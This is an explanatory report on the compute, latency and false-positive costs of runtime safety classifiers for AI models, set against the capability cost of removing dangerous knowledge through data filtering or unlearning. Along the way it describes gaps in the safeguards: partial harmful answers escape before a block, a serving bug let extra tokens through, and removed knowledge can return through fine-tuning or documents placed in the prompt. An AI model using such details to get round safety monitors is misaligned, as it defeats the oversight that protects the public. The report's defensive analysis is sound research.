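# The running cost of safety classifiers compared with the capability cost of removing knowledge from AI models

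## What each safeguard costs and when the cost is paid

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, and some of what it learns could help people cause harm. For example, a model that can tutor a virology student may also be able to advise someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers have two broad ways to limit this danger. They can leave the model as it is and use a second program, called a runtime classifier, to screen its inputs and outputs. Or they can attempt knowledge removal, which aims to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

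Both approaches use computing power and make the model somewhat worse for people who mean no harm. The two approaches incur these costs at different times, and researchers report them in different units, so the published figures are hard to compare.

### How a model is trained and served

A developer builds a model in a stage called pretraining. The model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, start at random values. The training program goes through the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicts each token from those before it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable next time. A smaller amount of further training usually turns this text predictor into an assistant. After that, the parameters stay fixed and the developer serves the model to users. When a user sends a prompt, the model calculates the first token of an answer,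 adds it to the text, calculates the next one, and repeats the process. Each step also produces many intermediate numbers inside the model, called activations, which normally serve no further purpose.

Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and serving users takes about two. One of the main filtering studies used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text, so training a model of that size takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The model would have to process about 1.65 trillion tokens for its users before serving had used as much compute as training. A popular model passes that total, but a little-used one may never reach it.

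### Where the safeguards act

A runtime classifier checks text while a model is in service. It is usually much smaller than the model it protects (the guarded model), and it estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system blocks the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe several of the company's classifier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their exchange classifier scores the prompt, then scores the answer together with the prompt as the guarded model produces each batch of tokens, so it can stop an answer partway. To save compute, they also built a cascade, in which a first check covers all traffic and passes a small share of it (the escalation rate) to a second check that uses more compute. The least compute-intensive first check is a linear probe,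 a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has to calculate anyway. These systems don't alter the guarded model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the knowledge stays in the model, and an attacker who gets past the checks can still reach it.

Pretraining data filtering takes place before the model exists. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, checked every training document against a list of technical terms. In the fuller version of their procedure, a small trained classifier then decided whether to remove each document that contained two or more of the terms. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, marked individual tokens instead. In one version they skipped the learning step on those tokens, and in another they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. Filtering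 need not shorten training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text again, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried a related method that keeps the dangerous text but steers most of what the model learns from it into small added modules, which the developer can delete afterwards.

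Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses one subject, the forget domain, while keeping the rest, the retain domain. As a comparison, Rathi and Radford used a well-known unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on forbidden text towards a random pattern and keeps its activations on other text close to where they were. Unlearning needs no new pretraining run, so it takes far less compute than other forms of removal, but a little further training on the forbidden subject can bring much of the knowledge back.

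### The two lists of costs

A developer that relies on runtime classifiers takes on the following:

- Building them. Cunningham and colleagues generated artificial conversations from a written set of rules, trained the classifiers on these, set the thresholds, and then had people attack the result, for more than 1,700 hours in the case of the final system. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to, so some of this work comes round again with each new guarded model.
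- Compute on every token served, for as long as the model is in use.
- Delay. If the system holds text back until a check has cleared it, the user waits. If it shows text straight away, part of a harmful answer may be out before the block comes.
- Harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

Removal brings a different set:

- Labelling the training text or, for unlearning, running the extra training. Labelling can be cheap in compute: O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their trained classifier used 0.83% of the compute of model training. Accurate labels are another matter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, argue that they are expensive at scale and that developers therefore fall back on crude filters, which take harmless text out as well.
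- A further pretraining run for every further version. A developer that wants one filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted laboratories has to train two, unless it uses removable modules or retrains the missing knowledge back in.
- Weaker performance in harmless subjects close to the removed one. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine at the level of tokens, their models also lost a little in biology, though nothing measurable in other sciences.

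A classifier has running costs, but building it is largely a one-off cost. Removing knowledge has recurring costs too, because the developer has to label any new text it adds to the collection and pay for the compute for filtered training with every new generation of models.

### What the studies measure

Compute overhead is the compute a classifier uses, as a share of what the guarded model uses to answer. If an answer takes 1,000 units of compute and the check takes 10, the overhead is 1%. Reported figures can use a different baseline, however. In its main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives the final system a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5%, which is a share of the compute used by Anthropic's previous classifiers, not the guarded model's.

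The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags for blocking, rightly or wrongly. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags. If a classifier flags 50 of 100,000 requests and 40 of those are harmless, the flag rate is 0.05% and false positives make up 0.04% of all requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment, where they ran the classifier on live traffic and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a company post about the same system, gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two descriptions are nearly equivalent if almost all flagged requests were harmless, but the measurement doesn't show how many were. The safest reading of 0.05% is as an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system flagged by mistake.

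The simplest way to measure removal is to compare accuracy on a multiple-choice test with chance. WMDP uses questions that are not themselves dangerous as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Its biology questions have four options each, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and a model that falls from 50% to 30% has lost 20 of its 25 points above chance. This comparison still needs care, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. To measure knowledge that should survive, they used MMLU, a general academic test in 57 subjects, and scored high-school and college biology separately. Separate scores matter because, if all subjects counted equally, a ten-point fall in those two would lower the overall average by only about a third of a point.

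Small research models often do too badly on such tests to show any difference, so researchers measure loss instead. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Loss is awkward to interpret because reducing it gets harder as it falls. Shilov and colleagues point out that going from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2.

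Several teams therefore convert loss into training compute by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss as the filtered one. On the forget domain, this gives the compute slowdown, which the developer wants to be large. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, the slowdown is a factor of 100. On the retain domain, the same calculation gives the compute penalty, which the developer wants to be small. If an unfiltered model needs only 930 units to match the filtered one on chemistry, the penalty is 7%, meaning that 7% of the training compute was in effect wasted on that domain. The penalty can also be negative when other text replaces the removed text, because the filtered model then trains more on general subjects than the unfiltered one does.

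Researchers don't use these names consistently. Shilov and colleagues also write "penalty" for the forget domain, where a 95% penalty equals a slowdown of 20. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's compute that would have been enough, so a ratio of 0.93 corresponds to a penalty of 7%. The conversions are exact, but the measurements differ. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to unfiltered models of four sizes, while Roland and colleagues fitted theirs to the progress of a single unfiltered training run, so small differences between papers shouldn't carry much weight.

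### Percentages of different things

The headline figures look comparable because most of them are small percentages.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Who bears the cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% compute overhead (Anthropic) | Compute used to answer users | The developer | With every token served |
| 0.05% flag rate (Cunningham and colleagues) | Requests | The user whose request the system blocks | At each block |
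| 0.83% for the labelling classifier (O'Brien and colleagues) | Compute used in training | The developer | Once per filtered collection |
| A fall in MMLU biology, say from 60% to 57% (invented) | Test questions | Anyone who asks about biology | At each such question |

Even the two compute figures are shares of different totals. The labelling figure is a share of the training bill, which is fixed when training ends, while the overhead is a share of the serving bill, which grows with use. The blocked requests and lost exam marks in the other two rows can't be converted into each other, so a developer has to decide how many of one it would accept to avoid the other.

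The last row also shows that removal has a continuing cost. The developer pays for the filtering once, but the gap it leaves stays in the model and affects harmless users whenever their questions touch the affected subject. They may not notice, because a weaker model still answers, whereas a blocked request is visible and the user can rephrase it or complain. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models sometimes gave coherent but entirely false replies when asked about the removed subject itself. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did much better on questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, but an attacker who has the right documents could supply them in the same way.

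None of the measures of capability loss from removal accounts for how often users ask about the affected subjects. A flag rate comes from live traffic and so reflects what users ask, while MMLU gives its biology questions the same weight whether biology makes up a tenth of a service's requests or a thousandth. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of O'Brien and colleagues' study, reports in its post *Deep Ignorance* that removing about a tenth of the training data did little harm on most general tests, but those tests don't show how much a given group of users would lose. Suppose that 2% of a service's harmless requests concern biology, and that removal spoils 3 in every 100 answers there. Then 0.06% of harmless requests get a worse answer, close to the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocks requests. If biology makes up 10% of requests, the figure is 0.3%. Both the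 share of biology requests and the rate of spoiled answers are invented, and a fall in test scores is only a rough guide to the rate of spoiled answers.

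## Experiments on the compute and latency of runtime classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic researchers estimated that runtime classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve one of the company's models. A year later, Anthropic estimated an increase of roughly 1% for a new system. Nobody outside the company can fully reproduce these estimates because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Its researchers explain in some detail where the savings came from, and Google and several groups that build open guard models have published figures for comparison.

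### The first estimate

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers. They fine-tuned both (trained them further for a narrow task) from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first classifier read the prompt before the guarded model answered, and the second scored the answer at every token as it appeared. In an earlier version, both classifiers were as large as the guarded model, and the researchers switched to Haiku to reduce the cost.

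They calculated the overhead from prices rather than by counting operations on Anthropic's machines. They randomly sampled 1,000 pairs of prompt and answer from the traffic of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The average prompt was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, probably because a prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents. They then applied the list prices that Anthropic charges outside developers for each model.

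In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the average request cost about 6.7 cents. The two classifiers together read 19,930 tokens per request at Haiku's price of $0.80 per million, which added about 1.6 cents, or 23.8%. This matches the published figure within rounding. By the same method, classifiers as large as the guarded model would have added about 89%.

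In this estimate, reading the prompt accounts for 97% of the classifiers' cost because the prompts are so long. The same classifiers would add a different overhead to a service with short prompts and long answers. List prices also include a profit margin, so the ratio of prices equals the ratio of compute only if the margin is the same on both models. To simplify, the researchers assumed that the fixed instructions around each text were already in memory and cost nothing to read again. They also priced one reading of each finished answer, although the real classifier reads the answer as it is written.

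### Reusing the guarded model's own work

The guarded model already reads each prompt, so a separate classifier repeats much of its work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tried to avoid this repetition in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They studied only prompts, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations it receives from the layer below. The researchers reused the guarded model's layers by fitting linear probes to their activations and by retraining a copy of the last layer as a classifier that shared all the layers beneath it. They trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers from smaller models of the same family, which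 needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the guarded model's compute.

The single retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as the separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The better probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. Retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers did not clearly improve on retraining one. The researchers report that the retrained layer uses 4.25% of the guarded model's compute and a simple probe uses 0.1%, but they describe both numbers as illustrative because the true ones would reveal details of the model's design.

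They then combined a cheap classifier with an expensive one in a cascade. If c1 is the cost of the first check on an average exchange, c2 the cost of the second and p the escalation rate, the average cost is

cost = c1 + p × c2

In this study the second check was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so c2 was 100%. A probe that used 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and escalated 9.9% of prompts would bring the total to 10%. The retrained layer used 4.25%, so it could escalate only 5.75% of prompts for the same total. The probe was therefore the best first check when the researchers limited the total to less than 5%, even though the retrained layer was more accurate. With either first check, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy.

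The study did not test attacks aimed at these classifiers; its attack prompts came from people trying to defeat other systems. The small separate classifiers may also have been weaker than necessary, because the researchers trained each on an amount of data proportional to its size. A developer who wanted a low-compute classifier for heavy use would train it for longer.

### Four systems and their relative costs

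In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described four systems and reported the compute each used relative to the first, which they set at 100. The first was Anthropic's own version of the previous year's design. The table adds a column that converts these figures into percentages of the guarded model's compute, assuming that 100 corresponds to the 23.7% estimated in 2025.

| System | What checks the traffic | Guarded model | Relative cost | Share of guarded model's compute, if 100 = 23.7% |
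|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Haiku 3.5 on prompts, a smaller model on answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 on prompts and answers together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | A model a third the size of Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 4.5 on about 10% of traffic | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Production system | A linear probe, then Haiku 4.5 on about 5.5% of traffic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.8% |

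The exchange classifier increased compute by half. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to checking answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of the smaller one used before. They accepted the extra compute in return for better protection, then looked for ways to reduce it.

The headline figure for the cascade combines the savings from two changes. First, the researchers replaced Haiku 3.5 with a classifier made from the newer Haiku 4.5 and improved the software that runs it, which cut the running cost to a third before they added the cascade. Second, they put a smaller classifier, about a third the size of the new one, in front of it. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks along with a good deal of harmless traffic. The low threshold is acceptable because a flag from the smaller classifier only sends the exchange to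 the larger one and does not block anything.

The formula gives the expected saving from the second step. If the Haiku 4.5 classifier costs 1 unit, the first check costs 1/3 and the escalation rate is 0.10, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first check accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A cost of 0.43 is a 2.3-fold reduction. Combined with the threefold reduction from the newer classifier, it should give about a 6.9-fold reduction, but the reported figure is 5.4. The inputs are rounded ("approximately one-third", about 10%, threefold), and their combined errors could explain the difference. Escalated exchanges may also be longer than average, so that 10% of exchanges contain more than 10% of the tokens.

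Because the first check accounts for 77% of the compute, reducing its compute can save much more than improving the second check. The production system therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. With c1 close to zero and p at 0.055, the formula gives 0.055, which is 7.9 times less than 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report a "roughly" eightfold reduction, and the two entries in the table, 27.8 and 3.5, also differ by a factor of 7.9.

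Compute fell by a factor of about 43 from the exchange classifier to the production system. The newer classifier and its software contributed a factor of 3, the cascade 1.8 and the probe 8. Running only Anthropic's updated classifier on all traffic would take about 50 on the same scale, or about 12% of the guarded model's compute under the assumption in the table. On the researchers' main measure, how often paid attackers found serious weaknesses, no system did worse than the one before it, despite using less compute.

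After the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts for 55% of the final verdict, and the score from Haiku 4.5 counts for the other 45%. This combination was more accurate than either score alone because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Including the probe's score requires no extra compute, since the probe has already calculated it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the combination on saved conversations about weapons, where it outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a hundredth of the compute. A hundredfold saving requires an escalation rate of no more than about 1%. In production the rate was 5.5%, so the combination used about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the same classifier on everything. The production figure is the better one for planning a budget.

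OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first check is a classifier that decides whether an exchange is about biology. There, p is roughly the share of traffic about biology, harmless or not, so it would be low for a general chat service and high for one that serves biologists. In Anthropic's design, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a laboratory's traffic would probably also escalate more often than the 5.5% average.

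### What the probe calculates

At each token, the guarded model produces a list of activations in every layer. The probe joins these lists into one long list, a, multiplies each number in it by a fixed weight, and adds the results together with a constant b:

z = w · a + b

The raw score z can be any number. A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns it into the probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%. The probe learns only w and b. Cunningham and colleagues found that it worked best with activations from all layers, and worse as they removed layers.

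The probe averages its scores across tokens because one odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the researchers used the mean of the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so a single score of 8 among zeros counts as 0.5. In use, they replaced this with a running average, which mixes each new score with the previous average. The system then needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

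Streaming also complicates training. The training data have one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful exchange usually starts harmlessly. If the method penalised the probe equally at every token, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. The researchers therefore weighted each token by e^z, where z is the probe's score for that token, so that the highest-scoring tokens dominate. This gives almost no penalty for a low score at the opening of a harmful exchange, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. False alarms also matter most in use, because a single alarm stops all the text that follows.

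Cunningham and colleagues estimated the probe's compute using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assumed that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier the size of Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version needs two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

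Google's figures support the paper's compute estimate for the small classifier but not its estimate for the probe. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.9 billion text parameters for the smaller model, which gives 7.8 billion operations per token. For the larger model it lists 1,416 million embedding parameters, which form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation in a layer. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, that implies roughly 5,400 activations per layer, not the 4,096 the paper assumed. Even with 5,400 activations and twice as many layers as the paper assumed, the probe would need about a million operations per token, which is less than a seven-thousandth of what the small classifier needs and about 0.002% of what the guarded model needs.

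Fitting a probe is also quick, but it needs a suitable training setup. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations between fast and slow memory took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed them during training and fitted several probes at once.

### How 3.5% becomes "about 1%"

The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. If the previous generation used compute equal to 23.7% of the guarded model's, the new system uses 0.035 × 23.7%, or 0.83%. Anthropic reports "roughly 1%" for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. It doesn't show its calculation, so this multiplication is a plausible reconstruction and may not be the method it used.

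The reconstruction assumes that the last-generation system in the 2026 paper had the same relative compute overhead as the 2025 system, but the two differed. In 2025, Haiku guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by checking both prompts and answers. In the 2026 comparison, the guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a smaller model checked its answers.

The two papers also seem to count compute differently. In the 2025 data, answers made up only 3% of the tokens that classifiers read. Moving the answers to a larger classifier should have raised compute by about 3% at most, but Cunningham and colleagues report a 50% increase. The difference may arise because the exchange classifier has to read the stored prompt again for each new batch of answer tokens. The 2025 method leaves out this compute because it counts a single reading of the finished answer. If so, the 2025 estimate was somewhat low, and the true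 share for the new system would be above 0.83%.

The classifiers' share of compute also depends on the size of the guarded model. A second check by Haiku 4.5 takes the same compute whichever model wrote the answer, so if one guarded model needs a fifth of the compute of another, the check's share is five times as large. Anthropic gave its 1% figure for Opus, its largest model line at the time, but ran the month of live testing on the smaller Sonnet 4.5. A developer that serves only small models can't assume that its classifiers would add only 1%.

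Escalation matters just as much, because the second check uses nearly all the remaining compute. If a service escalated a hypothetical 20% of exchanges instead of 5.5%, relative compute would rise from 3.5 to about 12.7, and the share of the guarded model's compute from 0.8% to about 3%, still an eighth of the 2025 figure.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They fitted probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with language models simply instructed to classify the same prompts. They note that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service, which is close to the 89% increase that 2025 prices imply for Anthropic's models.

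Kramár and colleagues' best probes had error rates close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two made fewer errors than either alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The probe alone decided the cases it scored very low or very high, and Flash judged the ones in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, Flash handled about 2% of the work. Kramár and colleagues also report an even lower error rate when Flash handled 8% of prompts, which would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone. The two results are probably different points on one curve. The error bars are wide and overlap at most of these points, so the saving in cost is far better established than the gain in accuracy.

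The error rate in this study is a weighted average in which Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Another weighting could favour another classifier. The cost estimate for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out the text it generates while reasoning, which favours Pro, but Flash was still the better second check at every budget.

Work on probes for Gemini identifies a cost of building classifiers that Anthropic's papers mention only in passing. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and simple probes trained on short prompts worked badly on very long ones. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit into the machines' memory. A redesigned probe, which picks out the strongest signal within short stretches of text, came close to the same accuracy when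 trained only on short prompts.

Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues do not report the live system's overhead, and they tested only prompts, not answers. Their results show that another company got large savings from the same idea, but do not confirm Anthropic's 1% figure.

### Delay

A classifier can add compute without adding delay. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard (an open guard model from Meta) and two other classifiers ran on a second graphics processor while the guarded model wrote a 200-token answer on the first. Each verdict was ready before the answer was finished, so the measured delay was zero, though the second processor still had to be bought and powered. The delay was measured to the end of the answer, but a service that shows text as the model writes it would need the verdict on the prompt before the first token appears.

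The delay from checking a prompt depends mainly on how long the classifier takes to read it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that reads the prompt and writes a single token, allow or block. At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, half of the checks finished within 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% within 57 to 61. These times exclude network delay, and the test limited prompts to 4,096 tokens, about a fifth of the average length on Claude.ai in the 2025 sample. Longer prompts would take longer unless the guard had already read most of the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the guarded model and, because it is smaller, need not delay the first token.

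Answers are harder to check because the system has to judge text that is still growing. An exchange classifier that started from the beginning with each new batch of tokens would use a lot of compute. For a 19,323-token prompt and a 607-token answer checked in batches of 50 tokens, it would run 13 checks and read about 256,000 tokens in total. With prompt caching, the classifier stores its intermediate results for the text it has already read and processes only the new tokens, so it reads 19,930. Caching also reduces the waiting time.

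Some guard models write out their verdict as a label, as a chatbot would. Doing this at every token would multiply the compute by the length of the label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an open guard with 0.8 billion parameters that instead applies a small linear calculation to its last layer, so one reading of the text gives a verdict at each token. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier works the same way.

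*ADTGuard* (2026) measured the delay of checking every token on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The guard added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or about 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token answer, and the delay per token hardly changed with the length of the prompt or the answer. Whether a reader would notice depends on the model's own speed. On the hardware used for *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a Llama model of similar size took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so an extra 2.3 milliseconds would increase the time per token by almost a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different hardware and models.

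Checking less often, and while the model keeps writing, removes most of the delay. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks an answer in chunks of about ten tokens and takes 36 milliseconds per check. In a simulation with 16 chunks, pausing the model for each check added 576 milliseconds. When the model kept writing during the checks, each check usually finished before the next chunk did, so the user waited only for the last check. Above about 280 tokens a second, the model writes ten tokens in less than 36 milliseconds and the checks fall behind. At 320 tokens a second they fell slightly behind, and the total delay was 102.5 milliseconds.

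A slow model is easier to guard without delay than a fast one. *Predict, Don't React* measures this by dividing the time for one verdict by the time the guarded model takes per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on each token arrives before the next token, so the system can stop the text without holding back any tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama took 99.2 milliseconds per token in the same tests, ten times as long as the small one. A guard that needed 36 milliseconds per verdict would keep up with the large model but fall behind the small one. Linear probes avoid this problem almost entirely because the system calculates their scores while the guarded model is producing the token.

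Sharma and colleagues also measured how often harmful text gets out before a block. They took 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part that the user would already have seen was still harmful. The serving software must also stop a flagged answer in time. In an earlier test, an error in that software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

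A cascade adds latency when a probe escalates an exchange partway through an answer, because the second classifier must then process the exchange from the beginning of the prompt. The delay is longest for the longest prompts. Running the second classifier on every exchange from the start would avoid the delay but lose the compute savings. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how long the second classifier takes to catch up or whether Anthropic withholds the text in the meantime. At their escalation rate of 5.5%, the second check and any delay it causes affect about one exchange in 18.

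## Refusals and false positives measured on live traffic

A classifier adds to the developer's compute bill, and its mistakes can block users' harmless requests. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic published several measurements of how often its classifiers block requests in real traffic, ranging from 44% for a prototype to 0.05% or less for later systems. The rates measure different things, and none of them shows how many of the blocked requests were harmless. All of them come from Anthropic's staff because outsiders can't see the traffic.

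### From 44% to 0.38%

Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype mainly to resist attack. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate they describe as impractically high. To lower it, they greatly expanded the written list of harmless topics used to generate training conversations, added more training data and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers covered the same weapons and had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

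The better-known figure of 0.38% is for a narrower system, which the researchers trained to detect only chemical weapons. They measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations.

In a company post, Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant. The researchers put a 95% confidence interval around each refusal rate, using the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of conversations. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations (an invented figure), the interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.3% without classifiers and from about 1.1% to 1.7% with them, so the intervals would overlap.

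That comparison treats the two rates as coming from separate groups of conversations. In a smaller test on chemistry, the researchers ran the classifiers on answers the unguarded model had already given, so the classifiers caused every extra refusal. If they did the same here, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, and the only uncertainty is how well the 5,000 conversations represent the rest. The same formula then gives an extra refusal rate of roughly 0.2% to 0.55% across all traffic. The lack of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers blocked nobody unnecessarily.

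The rate also depends on the classifiers' thresholds. Sharma and colleagues set them to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed limits on two public collections of prompts. One limit allowed at most 0.5% more refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a large set of real conversations with ChatGPT. With a stricter limit, the classifiers would have blocked fewer harmless requests and let more attacks through.

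### Shadow deployment

A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to measure a rate as low as 0.05%, because it would contain only two or three blocked conversations, and chance alone could easily halve or double that number. Cunningham and colleagues instead ran their production system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million requests, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so the second classifier flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

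Unlike a test set, a shadow deployment uses requests with the same mix of subjects, languages and lengths that the classifier will meet in use. No user loses an answer while the developer measures how often the classifier errs. However, the test doesn't show how users react to being blocked. In real use, someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it and be blocked again, which raises the count of false positives, or may stop asking about the subject, which lowers it. The timing may also have affected the results, since the test month included the end-of-year holidays, when laboratories and universities probably send fewer scientific questions.

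The table sets the four rates that Cunningham and colleagues report beside the three from Sharma and colleagues.

| System | Subjects covered | Guarded model | Rate on live traffic | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | All refusals |
| Improved version (2025) | The same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.74% | False positives, as reported |
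| Narrow version (2025) | Chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 points | Refusals added to the model's own |
| Last generation (2026 paper) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | Requests refused by the system |
| Exchange classifier | The same | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | The same |
| Two-stage cascade | The same | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | The same |
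| Production system | The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | The same |

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase, so it leaves out requests that Claude would have refused anyway, while the 0.05% is a share of all requests and includes any such refusals. The 2025 figure also counts conversations in a small sample and covers one type of weapon, while the 2026 figure counts requests over a month of traffic and covers four. A comparison of systems with the same scope would start from 1.74% and show about a 35-fold improvement instead of about eightfold, though the guarded models and the traffic would still differ.

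The newer design can't explain most of the improvement, because Anthropic's re-creation of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, about four-fifths lower than 0.38%. The cascade and the exchange classifier then roughly halved that rate. The production system uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute but refuses 140 more requests per million. Cunningham and colleagues measured these rates on traffic to different models, so the difference may reflect the users as much as the classifier.

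The researchers set the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Because the same threshold can produce different refusal rates on different traffic, another company that copied Anthropic's classifier and threshold may not get the same rate.

### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

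A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false positives, and nobody can separate the two exactly because nobody knows the true label of each request. The shadow deployment flagged 500 requests per million, which is consistent with very different false positive rates. Suppose only 10 requests in the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system caught them all. Then 490 of the 500 flags were mistakes, and the false positive rate was 0.049%. If instead 400 were real attempts and the system caught them all, the rate was 0.01%. Both cases are hypothetical, but the first seems closer to the truth for a general service, since few people try to build such weapons. Nearly everyone the system blocks could therefore be innocent, even though its overall error rate is tiny.

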